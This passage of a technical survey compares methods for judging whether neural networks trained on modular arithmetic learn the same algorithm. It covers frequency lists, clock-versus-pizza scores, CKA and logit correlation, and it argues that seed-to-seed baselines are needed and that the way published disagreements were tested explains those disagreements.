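Some of these rules are stricter versions of others. Two networks with identical logits must give the same answers and have the same logit frequencies and distance irrelevance. On S_5, a network that closely follows the ρ-set formula must have neurons that are both irrep-sparse and concentrated on cosets, but a network with such neurons may not follow the formula. Two networks can therefore differ under a strict rule and match under a looser version of it without contradiction. The results would conflict only if the networks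 matched under the strict rule and differed under the looser one.

Other rules can't be ordered from coarser to finer. Two clocks can have different frequencies, and a clock and a pizza can share all of theirs, so neither the frequency list nor the clock-pizza scores refine the other. Gradient symmetricity depends on how the logits would change if an embedding moved to a point that represents no number, so two networks could agree on all 1.4 million logits at p = 113 and still get different scores. The shape of the first layer doesn't determine the logits, since a disc can lead to pizza-like logits or, with the doubled-frequency correction that Yip and colleagues found, to nearly clock-like ones.

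### Two general-purpose measures

Researchers also compare networks using measures that assume nothing about the task. The simplest, logit correlation, is the ordinary correlation between two networks' logits across all questions and candidate answers. The logit similarity of Chughtai and colleagues works the same way but compares a network with a character instead of a second network.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the activity of two layers. The researcher runs both networks on the same questions and, for each network, takes the dot product of the activity on every pair of questions. This gives a table, the Gram matrix, of how alike the network makes any two questions. After centring both tables to remove the effect of average activity, CKA is the cosine of the angle between them, as the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025)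 explains. It ranges from 0 to 1, and 1 means that the two tables match up to scale. The usual linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where X and Y hold the centred activity, with one row per question and one column per neuron, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The two layers can have different numbers of neurons, and the order of the neurons makes no difference.

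A low score has more than one possible cause. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise in one of two otherwise identical representations can lower CKA to the order of √(k/P), where k is the number of dimensions that carry the signal and P is the number of inputs. For ten dimensions and the 12,769 inputs at p = 113, that is about 0.03. More generally, Chughtai and colleagues think it is unclear whether such methods measure the right thing, because networks are highly non-linear and may learn similar features in different ways.

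### One pair of networks under every tool

Take two invented transformers for p = 113. The first is clock-like and uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The second is pizza-like and uses 18, 27, 51, 55 and 56. Suppose that each gives its five frequencies equal weight, that their logits follow the clock and pizza formulas, and that their first layers form discs, as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found in both a published pizza and a published clock. The tools would then give these results:

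| Tool | Clock-like network | Pizza-like network | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | Same |
| Key frequencies | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 18, 27, 51, 55, 56 | Different |
| Logit variance explained by its own cosines | 100% | 81% | Same family |
| Restricted and excluded loss, own frequencies | Passes | Passes | Same family |
| Restricted loss, the other network's frequencies | 4.73 (a uniform guess) | 4.73 (a uniform guess) | Different |
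| Gradient symmetricity | Low | Close to 100% | Different |
| Distance irrelevance | High | Close to 0 | Different |
| Shape of the first layer | Disc | Disc | Same |
| Approximate cosets | Present | Present | Same |
| Logit correlation | 0 | 0 | Different |
| CKA of embeddings or logits | 0 | 0 | Different |

The high distance irrelevance assumes a clock with small imperfections, like those in trained clocks, because the score is undefined for an exact clock. The other tools give no verdict because coset concentration has no useful subgroup when p is prime, a complete ρ-set circuit would need 12,769 neurons for each frequency, and exchanging activity requires longer sequences.

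The zeros near the bottom of the table come from the networks having no frequencies in common, not from the difference between the clock and the pizza. For any question, waves of different frequency are uncorrelated over the candidate answers, so even two exact clocks would score 0 if they shared no frequencies. But a clock and a pizza with the same five frequencies would have a logit correlation of 0.90 and a logit CKA of 0.81. Both measures are therefore far more sensitive to which frequencies the networks use than to how the networks add.

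We can separate the two by relabelling. Multiplying every number by 4 turns the first network's frequencies into the second's (35 becomes 140, which is 27 mod 113), so the invented pair's frequencies differ only by a change of names. After relabelling, the frequency lists match, the CKA of the embeddings rises from 0 to 1, and the logit correlation rises from 0 to 0.90. Gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance still distinguish the networks. Most real pairs of seeds would still differ somewhat in their frequencies after relabelling.

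### Why a similarity score needs a baseline

*Grokking Can Be Steered* reports both measures for networks trained on addition mod 31 and seems to be the only study to give CKA between seeds on this task. It tests whether changing the learning rule changes the algorithm, using networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. The altered rule, credit equalisation, rescales the gradients so that every neuron in the first hidden layer receives an equally large learning signal. This spreads the computation across more neurons. The effective number of neurons, measured by the size of their outgoing weights, rises from about 154 to 254.

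| Networks compared | Logit correlation | CKA, first hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Two seeds, ordinary rule | 0.446 | 0.57 |
| Two seeds, altered rule | – | 0.74 |
| One network from each rule | 0.427–0.467 | 0.69 |

(The range in the last row also covers a third learning rule.)

Changing the rule produced no more disagreement than changing the seed. The CKA between networks trained with the new and ordinary rules is 0.69, while two networks trained with the ordinary rule score only 0.57, although only their starting weights differ. This seed-to-seed score shows how much disagreement to expect when nothing of interest has changed. Without it, the 0.69 could be misread as evidence that the new rule changed almost a third of what the network represents.

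The ordinary networks resemble the altered ones more than they resemble each other, which can be explained even if the frequencies of any two networks are unrelated. A network that spreads its activity over more of the 15 frequencies will then overlap more with every other network, whatever rule trained it. Under this assumption, the cross-rule score should be roughly the geometric mean of the two seed-to-seed scores, √(0.57 × 0.74), or 0.65. The measured 0.69 is slightly higher, perhaps because the study generally uses the same starting weights for the rules it compares.

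If agreement matches the baseline, the new rule adds no visible difference, but all the seeds could still have learned different algorithms. Much of the logit correlation of 0.446 may come from chance overlap between frequency sets. Waves in a + b − c explain 57 per cent of the ordinary networks' logit variance, and the remainder correlates at only 0.235 between seeds. The wave parts must then correlate at about 0.6, which is the correlation expected from two random sets of nine equally strong frequencies out of 15. On average, the strongest 6.7 frequencies were enough to recover 95 per cent of these networks' accuracy, so weaker waves probably make up the rest of the nine.

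The baseline also varies between sets of runs. In two further sets, the ordinary rule's logit correlation was 0.407 and 0.399, and its CKA was 0.590 and 0.594. Ten other learning rules had logit correlations with the ordinary networks between 0.339 and 0.467, and CKA scores between 0.518 and 0.659. The optimiser Shampoo scored lowest on both measures, but with three seeds per rule and a baseline that moved by about 0.04, we can't tell whether its networks are really less similar to the ordinary ones.

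### Where the published disagreements come from

Several disputes arise because papers differ in how finely they distinguish algorithms. Nanda and colleagues described their five seeds as variants of one algorithm, while Chughtai and colleagues rejected strong universality because seeds use different features. Their findings were much the same, but they asked different questions about them. McCracken and colleagues see one abstract algorithm where Zhong and colleagues saw two, because McCracken's template doesn't specify how a network combines its waves. The title of *Grokking vs. Learning: Same Features, Different Encodings* (2025) includes both verdicts. The paper compares networks that grok modular addition with networks that improve steadily, and finds that each neuron mainly uses one frequency in both kinds. The mean inverse participation ratios are 0.43 and 0.53, which the paper treats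 as comparable. Whether that gap is small again depends on how much the ratio varies between seeds.

*Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, which repeats its measurements in six seeds, warns that the same frequency number in two runs does not identify the same learned object. It therefore compares the distribution of a geometric measurement over each network's five strongest frequencies, rather than the frequencies themselves. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) similarly reports that Fourier structure is universal in language models' representations of numbers, but that a geometry allowing linear separation appears only with certain data, architectures, optimisers and tokenisers.

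Zhong and colleagues and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues disagree mainly because they examined different parts of the network. For transformers with constant and with learned attention, the distributions of the inputs at which first-layer neurons peak are only 0.034 apart in maximum mean discrepancy, but the distributions of gradient symmetricity, which depends on the whole path from embeddings to logits, are 0.775 apart. Even the smaller difference is statistically significant, because the test drew 20,000 points from each distribution, so calling the two architectures the same is a judgement that the difference is small. The results also depend on how each neuron is located. The torus distances of plain addition and constant attention are 0.30 apart when measured from each neuron's peak, and 0.77 apart when measured from the centre of its activity.

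Cutoffs explain less of the disagreement, but they can reverse a verdict. If the threshold for a "key" frequency is a logit similarity of 0.005, two networks that shared five strong frequencies but differed in one very faint one would have different lists of key frequencies, even if their logits correlated above 0.999. Restriction raised the loss in Chughtai and colleagues' transformers for C_113 but lowered it in Nanda and colleagues', most likely because a cutoff left something out. The boundary between clock and pizza also varies between papers. *Grokking Can Be Steered* puts it at a distance irrelevance of 0.6, whereas the typical ranges Zhong and colleagues give meet at 0.4, so a network that scored 0.5 would be classified differently under the two.

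Width and architecture explain why seeds have matching frequency lists in some studies and not in others. Very wide networks, like the one in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, use every frequency, while networks with a trainable embedding or a second layer usually keep only a few. Idealised width also partly explains the disagreement over whether networks learn irreps in a fixed order. Marchetti and colleagues predict that they do, but Chughtai and colleagues did not reliably observe it.

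The number of seeds matters most for claims about all networks. Five seeds that fit an account don't show that every seed will, because five random seeds would all fit about one time in twenty even if 45 per cent of networks were exceptions. The number of seeds also affected the clock-pizza dispute, because two example networks look more like separate kinds than hundreds of networks do. More seeds can't make up for a loose test, though. Among Wu and colleagues' 100 S_5 networks, only the stricter ρ-set account revealed any exceptions.

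The sharpest conflict was between Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues, who studied the same group with the same training set-up. They disagreed mainly because they used tests that the rival account would also have passed. These included Chughtai and colleagues' fit to characters and deletion of key irreps, and Stander and colleagues' interventions. The very low coset scores were the main exception. Wu and colleagues' later objection to the coset account is again about how detailed an account must be, because their proofs require it to specify how the neurons fit together.

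Because the clock and pizza formulas overlap so much, *Grokking Can Be Steered* measures how much the pizza formula adds to a fit that already includes the clock formula. For artificial pizza logits, it added 0.19 to the share of variance explained, so the test can detect a pizza. For the trained networks, it never added more than 0.0012, and their distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990. This is strong evidence against the pizza in these networks. But they receive the two inputs side by side, with separate weights for each, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues had already found that this architecture is at the clock-like extreme. The result therefore doesn't conflict with Zhong and colleagues' finding of pizzas in transformers.
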